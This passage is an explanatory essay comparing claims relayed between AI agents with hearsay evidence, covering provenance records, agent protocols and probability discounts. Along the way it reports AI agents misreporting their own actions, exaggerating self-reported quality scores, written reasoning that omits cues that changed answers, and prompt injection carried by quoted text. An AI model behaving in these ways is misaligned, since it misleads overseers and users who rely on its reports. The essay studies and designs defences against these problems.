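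Retrieval is also easier to check than eyesight, because nobody can replay what the bystander saw. If the software saves the page that the extractor received, anyone can find out later whether the extractor misread it.

### Memory becomes context

An agent's nearest equivalent to memory is its context, the text the model can use as it writes. When a job involves more text than the context can hold, the software may cut the oldest text or replace it with a summary. The agent then loses details, as a forgetful witness does, and its answer may give no sign that anything is missing.

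A person's memory, however, fades and can change when they talk to others about what happened. Text in a model's context stays unchanged until the software removes it, although the model may overlook part of it.

A model's knowledge from training is more like human memory, because it is imprecise and usually has no source attached. Suppose the analyst adds that the factory normally shuts for maintenance in March. If that came from training, nobody could trace it by reading the analyst's context, and the analyst probably couldn't identify the source either.

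When a witness has forgotten something, a court may accept a record the witness made while the memory was fresh. This remedy suits agents well. A saved search result is a record of this kind, and it doesn't depend on anyone's first impression.

### Narration becomes paraphrase

Narration is the closest match between human hearsay and messages passed between agents. A friend who retells the bystander's story and an agent that rewrites a message both choose new words, which can change the claim. The analyst made this kind of error by turning "possible" into "likely", and the models in the sweetener experiment made it by giving firm and tentative texts the same moderate tone.

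A lawyer can ask the bystander whether "it was red" meant the truck or the light, because the bystander had one of them in mind. Asking the analyst about "likely" would not uncover any further observation, because the analyst had only the extractor's record to work from.

Paraphrasing errors are easier to measure in models than in people, though. A developer can give the same model a thousand hedged sentences and count how many hedges it drops, which no court could do with the bystander's friend.

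### Sincerity becomes pressure

Of the reasons for the hearsay rule, doubt about the speaker's sincerity applies least well to AI agents. A witness lies for a reason, such as a grudge, and several exceptions to the rule depend on the speaker having no such reason or no time to act on one. Pace University's article notes that AI systems don't get startled, so the exception for excited utterances makes no sense for them. An agent also has no money to lose by admitting a debt, so the exception for statements against the speaker's own interest doesn't fit either.

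Distortion is more likely to come from training, which can reward answers that please users or look complete. Somebody can also plant misleading text in an agent's input. Either way, the result may look like a lie. In Kawada and Kellis's logic tests, models correctly rejected invalid answers when asked to judge them, then adopted nearly all of those answers with no obvious incentive to do so.

When a witness holds a grudge, a court can look for another witness who doesn't share it. Training affects every copy of a model in the same way, so a second copy called to confirm the first one's account would share any bias that training produced.

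### Exact copies and missing oaths

The hearsay rule assumes that people make mistakes when they repeat things. An agent's software can avoid such mistakes by copying the newsletter's sentence into every message. That sentence, "A supplier who asked not to be named thinks the factory might close in March", is only 15 words long. If every message had included it, the editor could have seen that both reports depended on it.

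Exact copying would prevent the errors the agents added, but not the supplier's own. The software has to do the copying, because a model asked to quote may paraphrase. Easy copying also makes double counting more likely.

The oath has no obvious counterpart for AI agents. A witness who lies under oath risks prison, but an agent faces no comparable penalty for getting a message wrong. Telling a model to be accurate may still slow the drift of a message along a chain, as the repeated telephone game suggested. The lack of an oath may not be a serious loss, since the original drafters of the federal rules doubted how much it achieved.

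It matters more that no agent has a duty to be accurate in the way an employee does. Courts trust business records partly because of that duty, and according to Pace University's article, a human custodian still has to testify to a record's regularity and trustworthiness. For the factory chain, the custodian would have to be someone at the manufacturer who was responsible for the agents' reports and was told when they were wrong.

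Courts also hope to learn something from a witness's manner. An agent's apparent confidence is a poor substitute, since Hu and Qu's small models showed high confidence in the wrong answers they had switched to.

### Can anyone cross-examine an agent?

Some judges have argued that confronting a machine is impossible or impractical. Welton (2024) disputes this and argues that a machine's characteristics should determine which rights of confrontation would be most useful against it.

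Agents can be much easier to examine after the fact than human witnesses. If the manufacturer has kept the analyst's instructions and input, and the same version of the model is still available, an examiner can rerun the analyst with the same context it had when it wrote "likely". A human witness will have forgotten things by the time of a trial and may have rehearsed the story with a lawyer.

The examiner can also question several identical copies of the analyst separately, or change the evidence and run the analyst again. A lawyer can't remove one fact from a bystander's mind to see whether the testimony changes. If the examiner replaced "possible" with "unlikely" in the extractor's record and the analyst still predicted a likely closure, that would be good evidence that the analyst's wording didn't depend on the record.

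Asking the analyst why it wrote "likely" is less promising. In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, Hoffman imagines a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent agreeing to an ambiguous contract overnight. A log can show what each agent received, what it was allowed to do and which tools it used. But Hoffman doubts that a trustworthy account of *why* it acted exists for most current models. When asked for its reasons, an agent composes a new answer, which may be different the next day.

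Hoffman cites 2025 research by Anthropic in which researchers planted cues that changed a model's answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned these cues in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. At that rate, the lack of any mention is weak evidence that a cue had no effect. If there is an even chance that a cue changed the answer, and the model never mentions cues that had no effect, then finding no mention of the cue lowers the probability that it changed the answer only from 50% to 43%. Later models may mention such cues more often, but Hoffman warns that incentives can also push reasoning out of the visible text.

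Hoffman drafts a contract clause that would bar the parties from using an agent's account of its reasons to interpret the deal. They could still use the agent's logs and prompts to show whether it had acted within its authority.

Questioning can expose some errors even when explanations are unreliable. *LM vs LM* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested a method in which one language model questions another about a claim and looks for contradictions. The method detected false claims better than the simpler methods in the comparison. It relies on a false claim contradicting other things the questioned model says.

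A laundered claim may produce no such clash. The analyst could answer many questions about the closure consistently, because "trade press points to a likely closure" agrees with everything else it has written. It is more useful to check what information the analyst received, and its saved input shows that more reliably than its answers would.

Questioning can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In Hu and Qu's experiment, simply asking the models to double-check sometimes had this effect. A model that changes its answer may therefore just be responding to the question, whereas a human witness who changes their story under questioning may have been caught in a lie or mistake.

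### Do jurors overvalue hearsay?

One argument for excluding hearsay is that jurors would give it too much weight. Experiments with mock jurors offer only limited support for this. *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence* (Kovera, Park and Penrod, 1992) compared reactions to eyewitnesses with reactions to people who repeated what eyewitnesses had told them. The mock jurors were sceptical of the second-hand accounts.

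Justin Sevier's later paper *Omission Suspicion* (2012) examines how jurors react when a lawyer offers a second-hand account instead of calling the original speaker. Jurors may wonder why the speaker isn't there, and that can count against the lawyer's side.

A receiving agent often has no reason to suspect that a claim is secondhand. Jurors know they are hearing hearsay because the witness says something like "she told me". The editor in the factory chain received two plain statements that the factory would close, with no sign that a supplier had been left out. Hu and Qu found that removing the speaker can even make a claim more persuasive to a model. Jhang's models discounted information labelled "Someone said that" only slightly.

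The fear that hearsay will be overvalued therefore seems better founded for agents than for jurors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the juror studies kept the attribution, which laundering removes. Jurors might be just as credulous about hearsay they couldn't recognise. People who read the relayed sweetener texts, also without attribution, found them more credible than the originals.

Jurors may also trust AI output because it comes from a machine. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules suggests in its draft note that judges warn them against this. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the advocacy group LCJ, asks whether jurors could properly test such evidence without an expert to cross-examine.

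### Would expert evidence be a better comparison?

The committee modelled its draft of Rule 707 on the rules for expert evidence, which is a good argument that the comparison with hearsay is misleading. Courts can test an expert's methods, and in exceptional cases the draft would let a party rely on validation studies instead of an expert. Courts applying hearsay law have no error rates for an absent speaker, because nobody can repeatedly test how accurately the same bystander reports a collision. A developer who can measure how often a summariser drops "might" needs to rely less on general assumptions about absent speakers.

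Many exceptions to the hearsay rule would also give absurd results if applied to AI agents. For example, courts are more willing to trust a description that someone gives during an event, because the speaker had little time to invent it. By the same reasoning, a developer would trust whichever agent answered fastest.

But an error rate describes how a system usually performs, and the purchasing manager has to judge one particular claim. An extractor that copies 99.9% of its input correctly will almost always copy a rumour correctly. Validation would show that the extractor was working well even though the supplier was guessing.

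Expert evidence has the same problem, as the substitute analyst's opinion in *Smith v. Arizona* showed. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether an expert may even rely on this kind of report when the analyst who wrote it isn't in court. According to the committee, most appear to think the expert may not. The committee has postponed any change to Rule 703, which lets experts rely on inadmissible material.

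Roth, in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, groups machine output with absent declarants' statements and information conveyed by animals. In each case, cross-examination can't expose the source's flaws, and Roth argues that evidence rules give opponents too few other ways to challenge the source. If Roth is right, agents do resemble absent witnesses, but the hearsay rule is a poor guide to handling them because it doesn't deal well with absent witnesses either.

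Under Rule 707, the origin of the information would still matter to some extent. The rule requires output to rest on "sufficient facts or data", so a judge would have to ask what information the agents had about the factory. The judge could find that in the newsletter's original sentence, but not in a study of the summariser's accuracy.

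## What should an agent attach to a claim it passes on?

An agent that receives a claim usually can't ask who said it first, how that person knew, or whether anyone has checked, as a lawyer could with a second-hand claim. The agent passing on the claim therefore has to attach the answers. The reasons behind the hearsay rule suggest which answers are worth attaching.

### A record for the factory claim

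Witnesses must have personal knowledge of what they testify about, so an agent passing on a claim should likewise state whether it observed the claim, computed it, inferred it or was told it. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a similar label with four values taken from classical Indian philosophy: measurement, inference, analogy and citation. Software can assign the label "told" without querying the model, because it can detect when an agent's only input was another agent's text.

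Courts want to know who the declarant is so that the other side can look for a grudge or a contradictory statement. An agent should likewise identify the original source as closely as possible. It should quote the exact passage, because narration can introduce errors, and give the claim's verification status, because nobody has cross-examined the source. Rule 805 requires every link in a chain to be tested, so the agent should also list the rewriting steps. Readers need a way back to the original, because a substitute for the source, like the analyst in *Smith v. Arizona*, can only repeat it.

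The summariser in the factory chain could have attached this record to "The factory will close in March":

| Field | Entry | False step it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| How the sender got the claim | Told, by the analyst. No agent has observed or computed anything about the closure. | The analyst's "likely", which needed new evidence |
| Original source | A supplier who asked not to be named, in a trade newsletter. How the supplier knew: not stated. | The extractor's omission of the supplier, and the analyst's "trade press" |
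| Exact passage | "A supplier who asked not to be named thinks the factory might close in March." | The summariser's "will" |
| Verification status | Unverified. Nobody has contacted the supplier, the newsletter or the factory. | The editor's "confirm" |
| Rewriting steps | Extractor: "thinks" and "might" became "possible". Analyst: "possible" became "likely". Summariser: "likely" became "will". | Each change of wording, with the agent that made it |
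| Way back | Identifier of the saved newsletter page | The editor's "two reports", since both would give the same identifier |

The exact passage is the most useful thing to attach. An attentive editor who saw it would have doubted "likely", "will" and "confirm". The verification status is needed to show whether someone has since telephoned the factory, which the editor can't learn from the passage. This status should have its own field. Hu found that models reviewing other agents' requests approve far more of them once an "unverified" label is lost, and that naming the source does not replace the label.

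The record goes back only as far as the newsletter. If the same supplier had spoken to two newsletters and asked both for anonymity, the two reports would have had different passages and identifiers, so the editor would still have counted one person twice.

### Five agents, with and without a record

Cao and Dou tested whether a record like this helps. They used claims labelled "not enough info" in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. The label means that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Each claim passed through five agents, which had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next agent, although nobody verified anything and no new evidence arrived.

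The researchers used five small open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each. Some chains used one model in all five positions, and the mixed chains always used the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite. Every claim went through each chain three times with different random seeds.

In the text-only condition, an agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the structured condition, it received a record containing the claim and its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return all of these in a fixed format.

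Cao and Dou scored the results with a separate model that judges whether one text implies another. They counted an output as equivalent to the original claim if each implied the other. If the output implied the original but not the reverse, an agent had added something. They set the cut-offs using 145 outputs whose labels a person had checked. They also split each output into single factual statements and counted how many had no support in the original claim or the evidence.

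| After the fifth agent | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Original claim plus additions | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Only part of the original claim | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
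| Original claim lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |
| Share of statements without support | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

These large differences appear in chains of a realistic length. In the one-model, text-only chains, the first agent alone reduced equivalence to 74.73%, a drop that accounts for about two-thirds of the total loss.

The agents were less reliable at preserving the record itself. An output passed only if its format was valid and its status, source, evidence and history all matched what the agent had been given. In one-model chains, between 84.32% and 93.57% of outputs passed at each stage. In the mixed chains, nearly all outputs from the first three agents passed, but only 64.60% of Mistral's passed at stage four. At stage five, 99.93% of Granite's passed.

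That recovery is misleading, because Cao and Dou scored each stage separately. An agent gets full marks for returning the record it received, even if an earlier agent had already damaged it. They don't report how many chains passed at every stage, but the stage scores limit what that figure could be. In the mixed chains it must be about 64%, since almost all the failures happened at one stage. In the one-model chains it could be from 52%, if the failures fell on different chains, to 84%, if they fell on the same ones.

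Equivalence in the text-only mixed chains also fell most sharply at stage four, from 79.27% to 41.60%. Mistral was always fourth, so it may be a poor relay in any position, or it may have handled the first three models' output badly. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it can't show that mixing models is harmful in itself.

The researchers also did not test the parts of the record separately, so some of the benefit may have come from the format. An agent may simply copy a claim into a box provided for it, but rewrite the claim when asked for a summary. Testing a chain that used the box but left out the source, status and history would help to settle this.

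All of these scores measure fidelity to the original claim, not its truth. A chain that relays a falsehood perfectly scores 100%, and one that corrects it is marked as contradicting the original. Cao and Dou also sent one claim at a time through an unbranched chain, so they did not test whether a record prevents double counting when a chain forks. They also did not test whether seeing "unsupported" makes a reader believe the claim less.

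### Let software do the copying

Mistral's failures are another reason to have ordinary software copy the source, passage and identifier from one message to the next. Software can also store each agent's input and output, which produces the list of rewriting steps. The model then only has to write the new version of the claim.

This works less well when an agent combines claims. Suppose the summariser writes, "The factory will close in March, leaving the company without brake parts for six weeks." The closure comes from the newsletter and the six weeks might come from the company's own stock database, so a single status for the sentence would be wrong for one of the two claims. The software could attach both records to the sentence, but the reader would have to work out which record applies to which claim. A better rule is for agents to pass on claims one at a time and combine them only in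 the final text.

### Sending a reference to the original

Records can be shorter if agents store documents and send references to them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a research tool in which several agents answer complex questions together. According to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, a lead agent writes the report from the other agents' summaries. If it also supplied the citations, it would have to reconstruct them from memory, because the source addresses would already have been condensed several times. A separate citation agent therefore reads the finished report and the source documents and attaches a web address to each claim.

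The AI Engineer claims that this design can separate "confident from correct", but a citation shows only where a claim came from. A citation agent that works last also has to find a document to fit a sentence that already exists. In the factory report, it could easily cite the newsletter for "The factory will close in March", because the sentence obviously came from there.

It would help if agents passed along a reference to the source from the start. The extractor would save the newsletter page and send its identifier with the extracted text. Every later agent would write whatever summary it needed and forward the identifier unchanged. Before writing "confirm", the editor could open the page and read the supplier's sentence, so the agents wouldn't need to paste the whole newsletter into five messages.

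The editor might not open the original document. Doing so takes time and tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for), and an agent with two matching reports has little reason to look further. A developer could require the agent to open the original before it strengthens a claim or calls it confirmed.

A web address alone is a poor reference because pages change. Kadaboina's scheme records a digest, a short code computed from the page's contents when the agent retrieved it. If the page later produces a different code, a checker must reject the citation. But a new advertisement could change the code even if the article stayed the same, so it is safer to keep a copy of what the agent read.

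### Do current protocols have room for a record?

Agents built by different companies need a shared message format. Two widely used formats are Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced for messages between agents, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools.

Neither has a standard place for most of the record. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the parts of an A2A message, including an identifier, the sender's role, the content and references to related tasks. The message has no field for a claim's source or for whether anyone has checked it. Developers can put this information in an optional metadata field, but the receiving agent may not understand it. A2A also lets an agent's owner sign the "card" that describes the agent. The signature helps to establish whose agent it is, but an agent with a known owner can still repeat a rumour in good faith.

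*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes how this gap caused trouble for an assistant at Eon, a cloud data company, that sends some questions to specialist agents. A specialist might answer, "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week." The main agent would then state the number as fact, because it had no information about which tables the number came from, how recent they were or what counted as success.

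Schifter's team wrote an A2A extension that sends the database query, the sources, their freshness and any caveats along with the answer. Readers can open the query, and the main agent adds to its answer a caveat based on the oldest data involved.

If the extra information is malformed, the software drops it and delivers the answer anyway. This keeps the assistant running when one agent has been updated and another hasn't, but the reader gets a bare number with no sign that its source record is missing. The software could instead deliver the answer with a short notice such as "source information unavailable."

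Other A2A extensions cover parts of the record:

- **Calls.** Stephens, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *A2A Extensions*, describe a log of every tool and agent that an agent called, with one agent's log nested inside another's. A reader could see that the analyst had called the extractor, but not which sentence depended on the result.
- **Citations.** BeeAI, a toolkit for building agents, has an extension that links a stretch of text to a web address, a title and a description. It has no field for verification status.

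BeeAI identifies the cited text by character position. In its example, an agent writes that Python is the most popular programming language for AI development, and cites a survey for characters 0 to 47. That range ends after "language", so the citation does not cover "for AI development". This precision is valuable, but it is lost when the next agent rewrites the sentence, because characters 0 to 47 are then different words. A record that quotes the passage survives rewriting better.

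Information about a claim's source is often available at the start of a chain. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity link passages in their models' answers to sources, in some cases with the cited text, according to LangChain, a software library for working with language models. A developer who passes on only the answer discards these links at the first handoff.

MCP lets a tool's provider label how the tool behaves, for example whether it can delete data. The label closest to provenance marks a tool that deals with outside sources, whose results may not be trustworthy. A March 2026 blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) listed a draft proposal from GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity labels. According to the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, the draft included an "attribution" label for results and rules for keeping sensitivity labels attached as data moves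 between agents.

MCP's existing labels are only hints, because a provider can lie about its own tool. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original discussion how software could use an untrusted label. The same question applies to every field in the factory record.

### Genuine citations that prove too little

A genuine citation can still mislead. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' evidence, lists five conditions that current systems often confuse: whether a citation is present, whether the source is relevant, whether it supports the claim, whether it contradicts the claim, and whether the agent left out other evidence. The newsletter attached to "The factory will close in March" is present and relevant, but it supports only the claim that the factory might close. If the owner had denied the rumour the next day and the analyst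 had ignored the denial, a reader who checked only the newsletter would not know.

Automatic checks can add to the confusion. Kadaboina's method fetches a citation's source, compares it with the quoted passage, and returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". It would mark the supplier's sentence "verified" because the newsletter did print it, and an agent further along could easily think someone had verified the closure. American courts avoid this mistake by asking what a party wants a statement to prove. An agent could make the same distinction in its record by replacing "verified" with "quotation matches the newsletter; closure not checked".

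Even a matching quotation doesn't protect against a fake source. Kadaboina acknowledges that the method can't stop someone from publishing a made-up article on a website they control.

### When the sender invents the record

An agent can also misreport its own actions, because its model has made a mistake or because someone has planted instructions in its input. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 and says that a person approved the refund, the tests passed and it fetched the order from the right website. Checking the sender's identity doesn't help, because the sender's own claims may be false.

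Ghosh's protocol requires proof of an agent's claim to come from records that the agent cannot write, so the agent's own report never counts as proof. The receiver marks every claim as proven, unproven or failed. Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which contained something false. A receiver using plain A2A accepted all 712 false messages, while one using Ghosh's protocol accepted 10 of them.

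A2A was bound to do badly, since it doesn't try to check claims, and Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test. The ten failures are more informative. In each, the evidence was real but out of date. A program had passed its tests, then failed them after someone changed it, and the sender cited the earlier pass. A record therefore needs dates, though even a dated record can't show that nothing has changed since.

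The method also works only for events that a computer system can record, such as fetching a page, running a test or receiving an approval. It could prove that the extractor had opened the newsletter, but not whether the supplier knew anything about the factory.

### Scores that agents give themselves

Attaching a score for how good the sender is at its job can backfire when the sender supplies the score. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents of varying quality, three of which exaggerated so much that their scores were the highest in the group. Giving every task to the agent with the best self-reported score produced an average quality of 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality.

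The result follows almost directly from the set-up, because a system that picks the highest score will always pick an exaggerator if exaggerators have the highest scores. Prakash tried 36 variations, and self-reported scores did worse than random choice in only 10 of them, mainly where at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a moderate or large amount. With fewer exaggerators or smaller exaggerations, using the scores could still be better than choosing at random.

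A test with real models is less convincing. Prakash used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku that was limited to one or two sentences but claimed the highest quality. Over ten tasks, choosing models by their claims scored 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random scored 9.30. Always choosing Sonnet, supposedly the best model, also scored 9.30, so the tasks may have been too easy to tell the models apart. Sonnet also judged the answers.

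*LDP* (2026), an earlier paper by Prakash, gives some reason to doubt that attaching records helps. When agents combined several answers into one, accurate provenance did not significantly improve the result (p = 0.47), while inaccurate provenance made it worse. The test may have missed a real benefit from accurate records. Still, the result suggests that an unreliable record may be worse than none, which is a good reason to leave out any field that nobody can check.

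Prakash's remedy is to label each score with its source, which may be the agent itself, measurements of its past work, a trusted organisation or an outside benchmark. The protocol also labels results as unverified or as verified by the agent itself, another agent, a tool or a person. These distinctions matter more than the score. The editor could reasonably write "confirmed" if a person had telephoned the factory, but not if the analyst had only reread its own work.

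### What the record costs

The factory record adds nearly 80 words to a six-word claim. A report with 50 such claims would need almost 4,000 words of records, and if every agent had to read them all, the developer would pay to process them at every handoff. The records would also take some of the model's attention away from the report.

Most of this text doesn't have to reach a model. The software can store the full record and show the next agent only "unverified, one anonymous supplier" and a reference. Ghosh's messages with a single claim are 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, far larger than the claim itself, but software checks them in about a thousandth of a second. Schifter's team similarly removes the rows of data from a specialist's answer before the main agent sees its provenance. Developers can reduce this overhead further by keeping full records only for claims that someone will act on. The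 purchasing manager might change suppliers because of the closure, but probably not because of the name of the factory's town.

Privacy is harder to protect. The supplier asked not to be named, presumably to avoid trouble with the factory. If the newsletter had an agent that attached the supplier's name, every company along the chain would receive it. The newsletter could send a code such as "source 17" instead. An editor could then see that two reports relied on the same person without learning who it was. But someone who collected enough statements from source 17 might still identify the person.

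References also help here, because the store can check who is asking before it opens a document. The purchasing manager might see the newsletter page, while an outside contractor's agent sees only that a source exists. Ghosh's protocol lets a sender reveal some parts of a record and hide others. The sender can therefore withhold evidence that weakens its claim, and a receiver that confirms the parts it was shown may not know what is missing.

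Exact quotations also increase the risk of prompt injection. If a web page contains a hidden instruction, a summary may leave it out, but a word-for-word copy delivers it to every agent that reads the record. It is safer to keep the quotation in storage and have an agent with no power to act compare it with the claim.

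## How much should confidence fall at each handoff?

A record can show the editor where a claim came from and who reworded it, but the editor still has to decide how much to believe it. Neither Rule 805 nor the English weighing factors specify a numerical discount. The editor can calculate one using probability theory if somebody can estimate how often each step goes wrong.

### Locke's copies and Laplace's witnesses

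In the seventeenth century, John Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that English courts accepted an attested copy of a record as good proof, but not a copy of a copy, however credible the witnesses. Locke thought the same principle applied to testimony in general. A credible person with first-hand knowledge gives good proof, someone who repeats that person's report gives weaker proof, and someone who repeats the repetition gives weaker proof still.

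Locke also complained about people who did the opposite and trusted opinions more as they aged. Claims that no sensible person would have believed when they were first made came to seem certain because people kept repeating them. Locke called this "an inverted rule of probability", which is a good description of information laundering. He argued that "no probability can rise higher than its first original". If hundreds of writers cite one witness, the claim still rests on that witness, and every citation is another chance to misquote.

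Locke gave no rate for the loss, but the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). He imagined an incident that reaches us through twenty witnesses, each telling the next, with a probability of 9/10 for each testimony. The resulting probability is 0.9^20, which is less than 1/8. Laplace compared this to an object that is clear through one pane of glass but hidden by a fairly small number of panes.

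The 1820 edition of Laplace's *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités* gives a more general formula. Laplace supposed that someone draws a ticket from an urn of *n* numbered tickets and that a chain of witnesses passes on the number. As the chain gets longer, the probability that the reported number is right falls towards 1/*n*, which was that ticket's chance before anyone spoke. A long chain of unreliable witnesses therefore returns listeners to what they would have believed without the report, but doesn't show that the claim is false.

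With a vast number of tickets, 1/*n* is close to zero, and the probability after twenty witnesses is 1/8, as in the first example. With only two tickets, it is about 51%, barely above the 50% of a coin toss.

### The factory claim in numbers

The two-ticket case fits a yes-or-no claim such as "the factory will close in March". Suppose each step reverses the claim with probability *e*. The claim is right after a step if it was right before and the step preserved it, or if it was wrong before and the step happened to reverse it:

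*new probability = (1 − e) × old probability + e × (1 − old probability)*

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives:

*new probability − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (old probability − ½)*

So each step multiplies the probability's distance from 50% by 1 − 2*e*. A claim that starts out certain has a probability of (1 + (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ)/2 of being correct after *n* such steps.

In the factory chain, the extractor, the analyst and the summariser each rewrote the claim. Suppose the supplier is right 80% of the time and each rewrite is right 90% of the time. The supplier then contributes a factor of 0.6 and each rewrite a factor of 0.8:

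*½ + ½ × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65*

The probability goes from 80% to 74%, then 69%, then 65%. These error rates are invented, and the calculation also assumes that:

- The claim is simply right or wrong, with no degrees of confidence.
- Before the newsletter appeared, the factory was as likely to close in March as not.
- The supplier is equally likely to be wrong whether the factory is going to close or not.
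- Each rewrite is as likely to turn "will close" into "will stay open" as the other way round.
- Each mistake happens independently of the others.
- The newsletter quoted the supplier correctly, and would have printed the opposite prediction just as readily.
- No agent checked the claim or added evidence.

Even odds are probably too high a starting point for the rumour, since few factories close in any given month. If the starting chance of closure was 10%, the supplier's word would raise it to 31%, and after three rewrites the manager should put it at only 17%. The rewrites still move the figure back towards its starting point, which is now 10%.

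The assumption about rewrites is also doubtful, because agents seldom reverse a claim. They are more likely to shift it in one direction, as the factory agents did when they changed "might" to "will". Suppose each rewrite had a 10% chance of turning "will stay open" into "will close", but never did the reverse. A final report that the factory would close would be right 67% of the time, close to the earlier figure. A final report that it would stay open would still be right 80% of the time, because no rewrite could have introduced that claim by mistake. A reader who knows which way a chain tends to shift claims should therefore discount only claims in that direction.

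The formula covers only whether the claim survives. It can't represent a change of tone, such as the drift towards moderate wording in the sweetener texts.

### When the second report adds nothing

The editor received two reports of the closure, each with a 65% chance of being right. When two equally reliable witnesses agree on a yes-or-no claim that started at even odds, Laplace gives the probability that they are right as:

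*p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)*

With *p* at 0.65, this comes to 78%. A third report would raise it to 87%. But the second report in the factory chain is a copy of the same summary, so the editor has learned nothing more about the factory and should stay at 65%.

Laplace's formula works for witnesses who make their mistakes independently. How much a second report should add depends on where the two reports parted company:

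| Origin of the second report | Probability of closure after both reports |
|---|---|
| Word-for-word copy of the same summary | 65% |
| Even chance of being a copy or fully independent | 70% |
| Same newsletter, with three separate rewrites | 74% |
| Different supplier, with three separate rewrites | 78% |

Separate rewrites of the same newsletter add some evidence, because two chains are unlikely to make the same rewriting mistake. But they all depend on one supplier, so Locke's ceiling applies and the probability can't exceed 80%, however many of them agree.

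Laplace warned that agreement counts for much less if false witnesses have been able to hear one another. The warning matters most for precise details. In an example from *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, two witnesses name the same number. One is right 9/10 of the time and the other 7/10. If there were only two numbers to choose from, the probability that they are right is 21/22. If there were a hundred, it is 2079/2080, because two mistaken witnesses would rarely pick the same wrong number by accident.

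Suppose both factory reports predicted the loss of exactly 412 jobs. If the reports were independent, that match would be nearly conclusive. But copying would also produce it, so when agents report the same unusual detail, that is a good reason to look for a common origin before counting the match as confirmation.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists false consensus from correlated failures as one of five sources of uncertainty in agents. It suggests weighting claims, arbitrating between them or keeping dissenting views. Keeping dissenting views would not have helped the editor, because no agent in the factory chain dissented.

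### Other ways to do the sum

Developers could also multiply the reliabilities together, use the weakest-link rule, which trusts a chain no more than its least reliable step, or use a method called trust discounting. On the same figures, the results range from 58% to 80%:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal formula | ½ + ½ × 0.6 × 0.8³ | 65% |
| Multiplication | 0.8 × 0.9³ | 58% |
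| Weakest-link rule | Lowest of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 | 80% |
| Trust discounting | 0.583 + ½ × 0.271 | 72% |

Multiplication gives the chance that every step was right. It ignores the possibility that a later error corrects an earlier one, which matters little when there are many possible wrong answers. If the question were which month the factory would close in, with all twelve equally likely at first, Laplace's general formula would give 59%, almost the same as multiplication. For a yes-or-no claim, multiplication gives too low a figure. The result approaches zero on a long chain, which would mean that the factory was almost certain to stay open because many unreliable agents had said it would close.

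The weakest-link rule has the opposite fault, because it gives 80% whether there are three rewrites or thirty. After ten rewrites at 90% each, the reversal formula gives 53%. The rule still sets a valid upper limit under the formula's assumptions, since further errors can only bring the figure closer to 50%. It also needs no exact error rates, so a developer who knows only that the analyst is less reliable than the extractor can still apply it.

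Trust discounting comes from subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang introduced in 2001. Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, considers it the closest formal ancestor of a weakest-link rule combined with corroboration. In subjective logic, an opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. The receiver of an opinion multiplies the belief and disbelief by its trust in the sender and adds the remainder to uncertainty.

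If the supplier's opinion is 0.8 belief and 0.2 disbelief, and trust in each rewrite is 0.9, the editor has about 0.58 belief, 0.15 disbelief and 0.27 uncertainty. Splitting the uncertainty evenly, to match the starting odds, gives 72% confidence.

This is higher than 65% because trust discounting assumes that a failed rewrite loses the information, whereas the reversal formula assumes that it reverses the claim. The methods agree if we interpret the error rates in the same way. A rewrite that preserves the claim 80% of the time and otherwise states the claim or its opposite at random is right 90% of the time, so we can set the trust in each rewrite at 0.8. If we also treat the supplier's 80% as 0.6 belief and 0.4 uncertainty, trust discounting gives 65% too.

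Trust discounting adds a separate figure, uncertainty, for missing information. If uncertainty is 0.27, going back to the newsletter might be worthwhile. A plain 72% could equally describe a closure that experts had studied thoroughly and still couldn't predict.

### Count the rewrites, not the handoffs

The loss at each handoff depends on what happens there, so confidence shouldn't fall by a fixed amount every time. An exact copy has an *e* of zero, so it multiplies the distance from 50% by 1, and even a hundred copies lose nothing. A step that replaces the claim with a coin toss has an *e* of ½, so confidence drops to 50% immediately. A step that always reverses the claim also loses nothing, provided that the reader knows to reverse it back.

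Locke's rule about copies of copies made sense when a clerk could make a new mistake in each copy. Software can compare two texts and find any difference. Laplace similarly thought printing could slow the loss of historical evidence, though not stop it.

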